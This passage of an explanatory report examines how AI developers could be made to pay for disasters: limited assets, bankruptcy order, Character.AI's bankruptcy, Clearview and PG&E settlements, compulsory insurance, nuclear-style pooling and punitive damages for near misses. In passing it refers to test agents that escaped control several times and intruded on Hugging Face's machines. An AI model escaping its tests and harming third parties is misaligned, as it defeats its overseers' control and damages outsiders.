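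This calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so spending the $300 million on care would remove the company's entire expected liability of $200 million. That is still more than this company would save, but a company with over $30 billion in assets would now take the care. Negligence therefore gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, provided that a court can tell how much care was enough.

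Liability gives a company even less incentive to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller but still leave the harm above its assets. A company with $20 billion in assets would gain nothing from installing a faster way to shut down its agents if that cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, because it would lose $20 billion either way.

In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard pointed out that limited assets can also lead a company to take more care. Money spent on care often comes out of assets that victims would otherwise take. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost that money anyway, so care effectively costs it less, and a company with few assets might even take too much care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that this effect applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, and that it matters less the rarer the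 accident is. In the example, the discount is 0.5% of $300 million, or $1.5 million, which is far too little to change the decision.

Unlike a small factory, which can usually harm only its neighbors, a small software company can harm people everywhere. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of startups that sell legal advice written by AI. These startups can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error could do far more damage than they could pay for.

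### Evidence from oil wells and factories

The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from Texas. An oil well can pollute groundwater if its owner abandons it without plugging it, and a small producer could once go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring every producer to post a bond, which guarantees money for the clean-up. The bond ranged from $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, so the economist Judson Boomhower could compare producers before and after deadlines they had not chosen.

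In the study, published in 2019, about 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by around 4–5%, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Groundwater protection also improved sharply. Some small producers may have left because they could not raise the money for a bond, but that would not easily explain why producers with worse environmental records were more likely to leave.

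Limits on liability also affect how large companies behave. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5–9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control. This is more worrying for AI than the Texas result, because a rich developer could run its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with little money.

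Both studies measured ordinary pollution, which happens often enough to provide data. No such data exist for disasters that have never happened, so the effect on precautions against them could be larger or smaller.

### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion

Trout asked which AI developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. The figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, so it is not an estimate of how bad an AI disaster could be. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout reached these conclusions:

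- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay.
- Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt.
- OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might raise it, if their investors did not panic.
- Elon Musk's xAI was in a better position than most startups because it had a very rich backer and a large supercomputer.

The reasoning about xAI is weak. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but because of limited liability, its victims could not normally make him do it. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but the same rule normally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. Victims would therefore need to show that SpaceX itself was responsible.

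More recent finances improve the result for the two largest startups.

| Developer | Finances | $20 billion liability | $100 billion liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132 billion profit in 2025 | Could pay from eight weeks' profit | Could pay from nine months' profit |
| Meta | $60 billion profit in 2025 | Could pay from four months' profit | Could probably pay by borrowing |
| OpenAI | $122 billion in investors' commitments, announced in March 2026 | Could probably pay | Probably could not pay in full |
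| Anthropic | $30 billion raised in February 2026 alone | Could probably pay if investors stayed | Probably could not pay in full |
| Mistral | Whole company valued at about €12 billion in September 2025 | Could not pay | Could not pay |

The figures in the table are rough, especially for the startups. Some of the investors' commitments to OpenAI were conditional, and investors might try to withdraw after a disaster. Still, paying $20 billion would no longer obviously bankrupt OpenAI. The known harm from the July intrusion is tiny by comparison, so OpenAI can afford to compensate Hugging Face.

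Trout concludes that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason why big AI developers might take too little care, and puts more blame on the race for market share. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which makes the conclusion more convincing, since it weakens a popular argument for compulsory insurance. One reason Trout gives is that the simple model includes only a company's current assets, whereas its leaders also care about future profits, their reputations and their jobs. This is a fair criticism, but those losses are limited too. Once an accident is bad enough to destroy the company, its leaders have little more to lose if the accident is ten times worse.

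### Valuation, cash and property a court can reach

OpenAI's valuation of more than $850 billion does not mean that victims could collect $850 billion. A private company's valuation is the price investors last paid for a share, multiplied by the number of shares. If an investor pays $8.5 billion for 1% of a company, the company is valued at $850 billion but has received only $8.5 billion. Most of the rest reflects expected future profits, and those expectations would probably collapse after a disaster large enough to require the money.

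OpenAI's valuation matters for deterrence because it measures what the owners could lose. They have a strong reason to avoid a $100 billion accident, even if the company could not pay for it. A in Shavell's formula is therefore much larger when it measures what owners could lose than when it measures what victims can collect.

Cash is easier to collect, but a company that loses money every month may have little left by the time a case ends. Other property may be out of reach:

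- Chips and buildings that the company rents belong to someone else.
- Lenders have the first claim on property the company has pledged to them.
- Money held by a separate subsidiary or in a foreign country may require another lawsuit.
- Employees' skills are valuable to a developer, but a court cannot sell them, and in California the staff can leave for a competitor the next day.

California has sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, but this may add little to what victims could recover. The foundation's main asset is its stake in the company, and that stake would lose its value in the same disaster.

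### The order of payment in bankruptcy

In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy law, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises its repayment or sale. The filing stops most lawsuits against it. A state can continue a case to stop dangerous conduct, but it cannot collect money separately. If the company sells everything it owns, creditors generally receive the money in this order:

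1. Lenders with collateral take the value of the property pledged to them.
2. The lawyers, bankers and others who work on the bankruptcy collect their fees, and the company pays the costs of operating since it filed.
3. Employees receive recent wages up to a limit, and governments receive many kinds of unpaid tax.
4. Suppliers, ordinary lenders and accident victims share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them.
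5. States and claimants receive fines and punitive damages, to the extent that these do not compensate for an actual loss.
6. Shareholders receive anything left over.

Suppose an AI developer sells everything for $40 billion after a disaster that did $100 billion of harm. Lenders take $10 billion of collateral, and the second and third groups take $2 billion. The developer had also promised to buy computing power for years to come, and its suppliers claim $40 billion for the broken contracts. The remaining $28 billion has to cover claims of $140 billion, so everyone in the fourth group receives 20 cents on the dollar. The victims get $20 billion and the suppliers get $8 billion.

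This example is realistic in one respect, because OpenAI has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. It also shows why many legal scholars think the order of payment is unfair to victims. If a borrower looks reckless, a lender can charge more interest or demand collateral, and a supplier can ask for payment in advance. Someone whose hospital loses power because of a runaway agent never had a chance to negotiate. Putting victims ahead of lenders would help them and give lenders a reason to ask about safety before lending.

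In 1991 Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman went further and proposed that shareholders should pay for any harm the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. In the example, the victims are still owed $80 billion, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe them $800 million. Investors would watch safety much more closely under this rule, but collecting from thousands of shareholders in many countries would be difficult, and no US state has adopted the rule for ordinary companies.

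Fines come late in the order of payment in bankruptcy, so a state that fines a bankrupt company usually gets nothing and takes nothing from the victims. But a fine that the company pays before it goes bankrupt can reduce what victims receive. If a company has $1 billion and owes its victims $1.5 billion, a $500 million fine would halve their compensation. A state that expects a company to fail should therefore wait to collect a fine until the victims have been paid, or give them the money from it.

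### From the families' lawsuits to Character.AI's bankruptcy

The closest example from the AI industry is the set of lawsuits families brought against the chatbot company Character.AI. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a long and partly sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, and other families later sued too. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms.

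Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that its legal problems were not the main cause of its bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have lost money even if nobody had sued it, so its failure is weak evidence on whether lawsuits can destroy a healthy AI company. The case is much more useful for showing what happens to victims when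 a company runs out of money for other reasons.

The winning bid for Character.AI's chatbot service at the December auction was "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration," according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A New York venture fund set up the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, in November, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end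 of the month.

The two bids total about $52 million, roughly 5% of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023. The cash portion is $44.7 million, less than the debt the company reported when it filed, and creditors will probably not receive all of it. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December, and it would have to pay its operating costs for that period before paying creditors.

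The number of people claiming a share is also unclear. The company listed more than 200 parties as possible creditors, but as of mid-October it had not filed a full list of its debts or explained how it would treat the lawsuits. If $25 million were left for creditors in the fourth group and they were owed $50 million, they would receive 50 cents on the dollar. If new lawsuits added $200 million in valid claims, they would receive 10 cents.

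On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 of them moved to block a sale because of the risk to children's data (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). They counted 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors. The company says it will not transfer these accounts or their data to the buyer.

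Victims' interests conflict over the sale of user data. A buyer may pay more if it receives more data, which would leave more money for families with claims. But some of that money would come from selling other children's private conversations. The states were right to resist this, even if it lowered the price.

### What the families might recover elsewhere

Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the app and the AI models without the old debts, and victims can claim only against the money the buyer pays. Few buyers would otherwise bid for a company with unresolved lawsuits, but this means the same chatbot can continue under new owners who owe nothing to the people it harmed before the sale.

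One exception could matter for people who do not yet know they have a claim. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009 under a similar order, without telling drivers about a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some of those drivers to sue the new company because they had had no fair chance to object. Character.AI's users could try the same argument if the company failed to give them proper notice.

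Google is the most obvious source of further money. It was a defendant in the families' lawsuits and could pay any plausible judgment. A claimant would have to prove that Google shares the responsibility, and in some states a defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. The founders are another possibility. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan cannot protect third parties like these from lawsuits unless the claimants agree. Insurance may also cover some claims, but the amount and exclusions are not public.

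Creditors can sometimes recover money that left a company before it went bankrupt. In August 2024, between Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology, hired its founders and bought out its investors. Federal bankruptcy law covers unfair transfers only from the previous two years, which excludes the deal by about ten weeks, but many state laws allow four years. A creditor would still have to show that the deal cheated Character.AI's creditors or left the company without enough money. That would be difficult because Character.AI received some of Google's money and operated for two more years.

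The families who settled in January may already have been paid, perhaps by Google. If Character.AI still owes them anything, they are waiting with its other creditors. What everyone else receives will depend on how much the auction raises and who else files a claim, and hardly at all on how badly the chatbot hurt them. The people who profited most may lose nothing, because they sold their shares more than two years before the bankruptcy.

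### Clearview AI's settlement in shares

Clearview AI found a way to compensate people even though it didn't have enough money to pay them. It had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition system, which it sells mainly to the police. An Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 for each careless misuse of their facial data and $5,000 for each reckless one. If a million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times what the company was worth.

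In a settlement that a federal judge approved in March 2025, the people in Clearview's database agreed to take a financial stake equal to 23% of the company. The stake was worth about $52 million, based on the settlement's $225 million valuation of the company. They receive money if Clearview sells itself or offers shares to the public. Alternatively, a court-appointed representative can demand 17% of its revenue until September 2027.

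This arrangement spares the company's cash and gives the victims more than they would probably have received if Clearview had gone bankrupt. It resembles the fine in newly issued shares that John Coffee proposed, except that the shares go to the victims rather than to the state.

The settlement is still a poor match for the harm. After lawyers' fees of about 39%, roughly $32 million would remain. If a million people claimed equal shares, each would get about $32, compared with at least $1,000 under the law. If the company doubled in value, they would each get about $63, and if it failed, they would get nothing, although the harm to their privacy would be the same either way.

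More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to stop using the photographs. They had a good point, because the victims now earn more if the company sells its face recognition to more customers, the practice they sued over. A similar settlement with an AI developer would let the victims of a reckless test profit from the developer's later commercial success. Such a settlement would be easier to defend if a court also ordered the developer to make its tests safer.

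### PG&E's fund for fire victims

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to much of northern and central California, shows how compensating victims with shares can work when the losses are far larger. Its equipment started several wildfires between 2015 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and estimated that it could owe more than $30 billion.

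It left bankruptcy in July 2020 after agreeing to settle with three main groups:

- Individual victims received a trust fund worth $13.5 billion on paper, half of it in PG&E shares.
- Insurers, which had already paid many homeowners, received $11 billion in cash for claims of about $20 billion.
- Local governments and other public bodies received about $1 billion.

The trust received about 477 million shares, meant to be worth $6.75 billion. But when PG&E left bankruptcy, its shares traded at about $9, so the trust's holding was worth only about $4.3 billion. Families who had lost their homes faced either a quick sale at a low price or a long wait for a better one. The trust sold the shares gradually as the price recovered. By 2024 it was paying people about 70% of what it had decided they were owed. That was a higher percentage than the insurers received, but the insurers had been paid in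 cash years earlier.

The trust for PG&E's fire victims was better than an equal payment to everyone, because its staff assessed each person's losses, so a family that had lost a relative received much more than one that had lost only a fence. But PG&E and the victims' lawyers set the total before anyone had added up those losses. Existing shareholders also kept part of the company, although in an ordinary bankruptcy they would have received nothing until the victims had been paid in full. The victims voted for the plan anyway, in part because rejecting it could have delayed their money for years.

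Victims of an AI disaster would take a bigger risk by accepting shares than the victims of PG&E's fires did. PG&E's customers had no other company to buy electricity from, so it kept earning money after the fires and its shares recovered. But ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes. If they did so after a disaster, OpenAI's shares might never recover, and victims paid in shares would lose their compensation.

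## Whether the money can be secured before the harm

Securing compensation money before a disaster would spare victims from having to accept shares in a damaged company. Lawmakers could require a developer to buy insurance or hold more capital. They could also make its competitors or investors share the cost of compensation, or have the government cover the largest losses for a fee.

In the previous section's example, a company with $20 billion in assets declines to spend $300 million on care that would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, because the care would reduce its expected payments by only $100 million. Suppose the law requires the company to carry $20 billion of insurance. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, it is $200 million without the care and $100 million with it. The care would now also save the company $100 million in premiums, but the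 total saving of $200 million is still less than the $300 million cost.

The table applies other schemes to the same company.

| Scheme | Who pays the victims | Amount available | Saving from extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The company | $20 billion | $100 million |
| $20 billion of insurance | The company and its insurer | $40 billion | $200 million |
| Capital requirement of $60 billion | The company | $60 billion | $300 million |
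| Pool with up to $15 billion from each of four competitors | The company, then its competitors | $80 billion | $100 million, plus $300 million for the competitors |
| $20 billion of insurance, then $60 billion of government cover | The company, its insurer and the government | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Full liability for a rich parent company | The company, then its parent | $100 billion | $500 million for the group |

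A company saves on premiums by taking care only if whoever sets the premium can tell how careful it is. If the insurer charges $200 million either way, taking care saves the company only $100 million, the same as with no insurance.

### Compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to provide enough capital. This would give a more cautious outsider a say in the decision, and the company would start paying for the risk before any accident. But a rule about deployment would not have covered the July intrusion, because the main model was still a research prototype. The requirement would have to cover internal tests too.

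Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore warn that insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, insurance could cover more accidents, but Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims would pay twice, once for their own health insurance and again, through higher prices, for the developer's insurance. This objection is strong for everyday injuries but weaker for a disaster that would overwhelm the victims' own insurers.

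Insurance can also make a company less careful. If a policy covers the first $20 billion of harm, the company loses nothing in a $20 billion accident. Weil would therefore prefer a policy that pays only after the company has used up its own assets.

### What developers can buy in 2026

A developer required to buy $20 billion of cover today would not find it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers' existing exposure to AI is mostly in policies that never mention it. Insurers did not price these policies with AI in mind, and many are now excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own forms. US regulators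 have so far approved more than 80% of such forms.

AI-specific policies cover up to $50 million, so it would take 400 of the largest ones to reach $20 billion. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data on incidents and agreed on safety standards. The think tank CSIS is more pessimistic in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, citing an assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. The main problem is that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist.

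Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Their forecast is reasonable for ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. It is less reassuring about disasters, because many cyber insurers still exclude attacks by foreign governments and attacks on critical infrastructure.

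The leading developers do not publish their insurance policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of the harm in the example. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had struggled to get insurance. Trout expects that developers' ordinary policies cover most small accidents but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A policy might therefore cover repairs to Hugging Face's machines but not the losses from a blackout.

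### Which insurance law might reduce the danger

In the 2025 study, Trout concluded that compulsory insurance could make catastrophes less likely, but only under a carefully designed law. A law that made many AI companies buy $100 million policies against all kinds of harm would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, exclude disasters where they could, and mostly wait to learn the size of the risks from claims. The biggest developers would buy their policies from captives, insurance companies they own, so no outsider would check their safety.

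Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. Captive insurers would not qualify, and policies could not exclude harms such as a biological attack or the failure of a power grid. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the policy's limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

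Insurers would probably refuse to sell cover above about $500 million. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the state could force commercial insurers to share the risk.

The premium alone would barely change the company's calculation. In the running example, another $2 billion of insurance increases the saving from extra care by only $10 million. Trout's argument depends on what the insurer would do, since it could inspect its few customers closely, fund safety research and refuse cover to a developer that ran dangerous tests without monitoring.

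Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, develops safety standards and insurance for AI agents. The company did not fund the study and would not obviously gain from a nonprofit mutual, but it does benefit from the idea that insurers can make AI safer.

### What insurance did for cybersecurity

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The department hoped that insurers would make companies secure their computers, much as fire insurers had encouraged building owners to install sprinklers. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the market grew but did little to improve security.

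They give several reasons. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers had poor data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Ransom demands surged in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company uses two-step logins but miss an old account without one. Most ended up setting premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so customers saved little by improving their security.

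A second article by Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), warns that insurers may help customers avoid liability instead of accidents. The lawyers that cyber insurers provide sometimes keep details of an attack out of the records in case someone sues. An insurer's lawyers might similarly have advised OpenAI not to publish its August reports.

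Trout replies that an insurer unable to price safety precisely can still refuse to cover a company without basic safeguards. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding a risky activity too quickly.

Trout also expects ordinary AI insurance to do little for safety, which narrows the disagreement. A mutual with five customers could afford to send engineers to all of them, but a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers could not. Schwarcz and Wolff point out, however, that nobody knows which safeguards work best for many AI systems, and a mutual would not solve that. They would rather have the government require audits and incident reports, which would also give insurers the data they lack.

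### Minimum capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses. A similar rule could make an AI developer keep enough safe assets to pay for an accident. The developer would then be risking its own money, so nobody outside it would have to judge how careful it was.

The disadvantage is the cost. The company in the example would need another $40 billion before the precaution made financial sense. If its investors want a return of 10% a year and safe government bonds pay 4%, keeping $40 billion in bonds costs them $2.4 billion a year, eight times the price of the precaution. If officials know which precaution they want, ordering the company to take it would be much cheaper.

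A capital rule would also favor the richest developers. Alphabet could comply easily, while a startup like Mistral might have to sell itself to a larger company. Trout doubts that the rule would influence the people in charge, and guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. Oil producers in Texas did respond when the state made them guarantee money for clean-up, but the smallest companies responded most.

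### How nuclear operators share the bill

The US nuclear industry has a scheme that costs its members much less in advance, because most of the money is due only after an accident. Congress created it in 1957, when companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe how it works:

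1. Each plant site has $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This provides another $15 billion.
3. If that is still not enough, each owner can owe a further 5%, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion.
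4. Beyond this limit the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay more. The law does not specify where the money would come from.

Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defenses. Victims therefore do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. But they could wait more than six years for the full amount, because each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year.

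The scheme worked well in its largest test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The private insurance covered the claims and legal costs, which came to about $71 million. No accident has been expensive enough to require contributions from other operators, so nobody knows how smoothly they would pay.

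Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because the nuclear industry does not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, about half as much.

The shared bill gives operators a reason to watch each other, since each could owe up to $166 million per reactor for someone else's mistake. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Insurance is only part of the reason the industry is safe,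 because the regulator also licenses every plant and can shut it down.

### Adapting the nuclear scheme to AI

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposed similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. They would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could claim only against the developer. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their work.

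Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. A cap of $200 billion would be ten times that, so other developers or the government would have to provide most of the money. Sharing the cost is harder in AI than in nuclear power because the AI industry has so few companies. Nuclear operators raise $15 billion by paying $158 million for each of 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount.

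In the running example, each of four competitors contributes up to $15 billion. This gives the company that causes the accident no extra reason to be careful, since the accident bankrupts it anyway. But its extra care would save each competitor $75 million in expected contributions, or $300 million in total. This and the company's own saving of $100 million add up to more than the care costs, so the competitors have good reason to insist on it. The scheme works only if they can inspect each other's tests and enforce safety rules. Otherwise, a reckless developer can pass most of its losses on to its rivals.

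The contributions might also fall due when developers would struggle to pay them. Other nuclear plants can keep selling electricity after an accident, but an AI disaster at OpenAI could frighten away Anthropic's customers and investors too, just as Anthropic received a bill for $15 billion.

Catastrophe bonds would avoid this, because investors pay in advance and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But they provide only about 0.5% of the cover for cyberattacks, according to Trout and colleagues, and buyers would still need someone to estimate the risk.

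Weil objects to any cap on liability. In his view, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A developer that owes nothing above $200 billion has no financial reason to prevent a $200 billion accident from becoming a $2 trillion one. This is a serious objection to the cap, but the shared bill could exist without one.

### Government cover for a premium

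A government often has to help the victims of a large disaster, whether or not it has promised to. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggested charging developers for that help in advance, with a premium based on the risk each one creates. In the example, the government covers the last $60 billion of harm, and a fair premium would be $600 million without the extra care and $300 million with it. The care therefore saves the company $300 million in premiums, on top of the $200 million it saves on insurance and its own losses. The total saving of $500 million equals the care's value to society, so the company pays for the care.

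The premium is hard to set. If officials put the chance of an accident at 0.1% when it was really 1%, they would charge $60 million and leave taxpayers carrying a risk worth $600 million. Trout and colleagues point out that governments have one advantage in judging the risk, because they can run classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Free government cover is easier to enact, but it can encourage people to take more risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted major construction projects. Congress then agreed to share the cost of future attacks without charging a premium in advance. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this subsidy has increased risk-taking.

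### Investors and parent companies

Lawmakers could instead adopt Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal to make shareholders pay what the company cannot. US law had a milder version of this rule until the 1930s, when shareholders of a failed national bank could still owe up to the face value of their shares as an extra payment. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that officials had collected about half of what they demanded.

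Some of OpenAI's owners would be much easier to collect from than others. Suppose a disaster leaves $80 billion unpaid, and shareholders owe it in proportion to their stakes. Microsoft, with about 27% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring, would owe $21.6 billion and could pay. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26%, would owe $20.8 billion, but its main asset is its stake in the ruined company. An employee with 0.01% would owe $8 million and might lose a home. Investors with a lot to lose might sell their shares to buyers with nothing a court could take, which would leave the company with owners who cared less about safety.

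A narrower rule would apply only to parent companies. Alphabet would be liable for an AI subsidiary, and SpaceX for xAI. Victims could collect from a single rich owner, and a developer could not avoid liability by moving its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with few assets. The rule would do little at OpenAI, where the foundation controls the company but could not pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

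All these schemes depend on someone being able to pay after a disaster. Weil would have courts collect money before one happens. If a company caused an accident that was small enough for it to afford but showed that it had risked a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger accident, even though it did not happen.

Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* for each victim's share:

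S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages one victim receives.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is their probability multiplied by their size.
- CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate.
- EP measures how far preventing this kind of injury also prevents a disaster. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
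- EA is the average of the same measure across all compensable injuries.

Weil imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carries a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, N is $2 billion, and each person receives $20 million in punitive damages.

The last part of the formula discourages companies from preventing only the small accidents. OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by blocking its agents from that one website, but the agents would have been just as dangerous to everyone else. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might do this and wants courts to give this part of the formula heavy weight.

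### The formula applied to Hugging Face

The July intrusion is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did modest harm and revealed a larger danger. Suppose Hugging Face lost $8 million of the victims' total $10 million, and the two E values are equal. Hugging Face would then receive 80% of N. The table shows the result for three estimates of the chance that the tests would cause a $1 trillion disaster.

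| Chance of disaster | N | Punitive damages for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $800 million |

The $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face requested would correspond to a chance of 1 in 8,000. Nobody can currently measure such a risk precisely enough to choose between the rows. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the danger, which is true, but many policies need only a rough one. A regulator can order $1 million of monitoring if it would clearly prevent more than $1 million of expected harm, whereas a jury using the formula has to choose between $8 million and $800 million.

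The jury would have to decide what OpenAI should have estimated when it made its decision. By 7 July staff had seen agents escape three times, so a reasonable estimate would have been higher than in May. Jurors should not raise the estimate further just because the intrusion happened.

Weil also suggests basing CT on the harm that actually occurred, which would make the damages too low. Suppose N is $100 million and a careless test has a one-in-four chance of causing an intrusion. If victims receive $100 million only when an intrusion happens, the company expects to pay $25 million. Courts would have to award $400 million for the expected payment to reach $100 million. Basing CT on the compensable harm that the company should have expected before the test would correct this.

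The legal obstacles are at least as large. Hugging Face has not sued, so a court cannot award it punitive damages. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes them only if someone senior was responsible. A careless decision by ordinary staff to resume testing would not qualify. The $80 million in the middle row is also ten times Hugging Face's assumed loss, a ratio the Supreme Court rarely accepts. Weil acknowledges the problems of intent and size and argues that courts or legislatures could change the rules.

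California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so a developer's compulsory insurance would not cover them unless the legislature changed that rule as well.

For the worst disasters, the formula can produce damages that the company cannot pay. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, but the company in the example has $20 billion. Weil also concedes that the approach fails if a disaster is likely to come without a smaller accident first, because there would be no near miss to punish.

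### Harms that no scheme can cover

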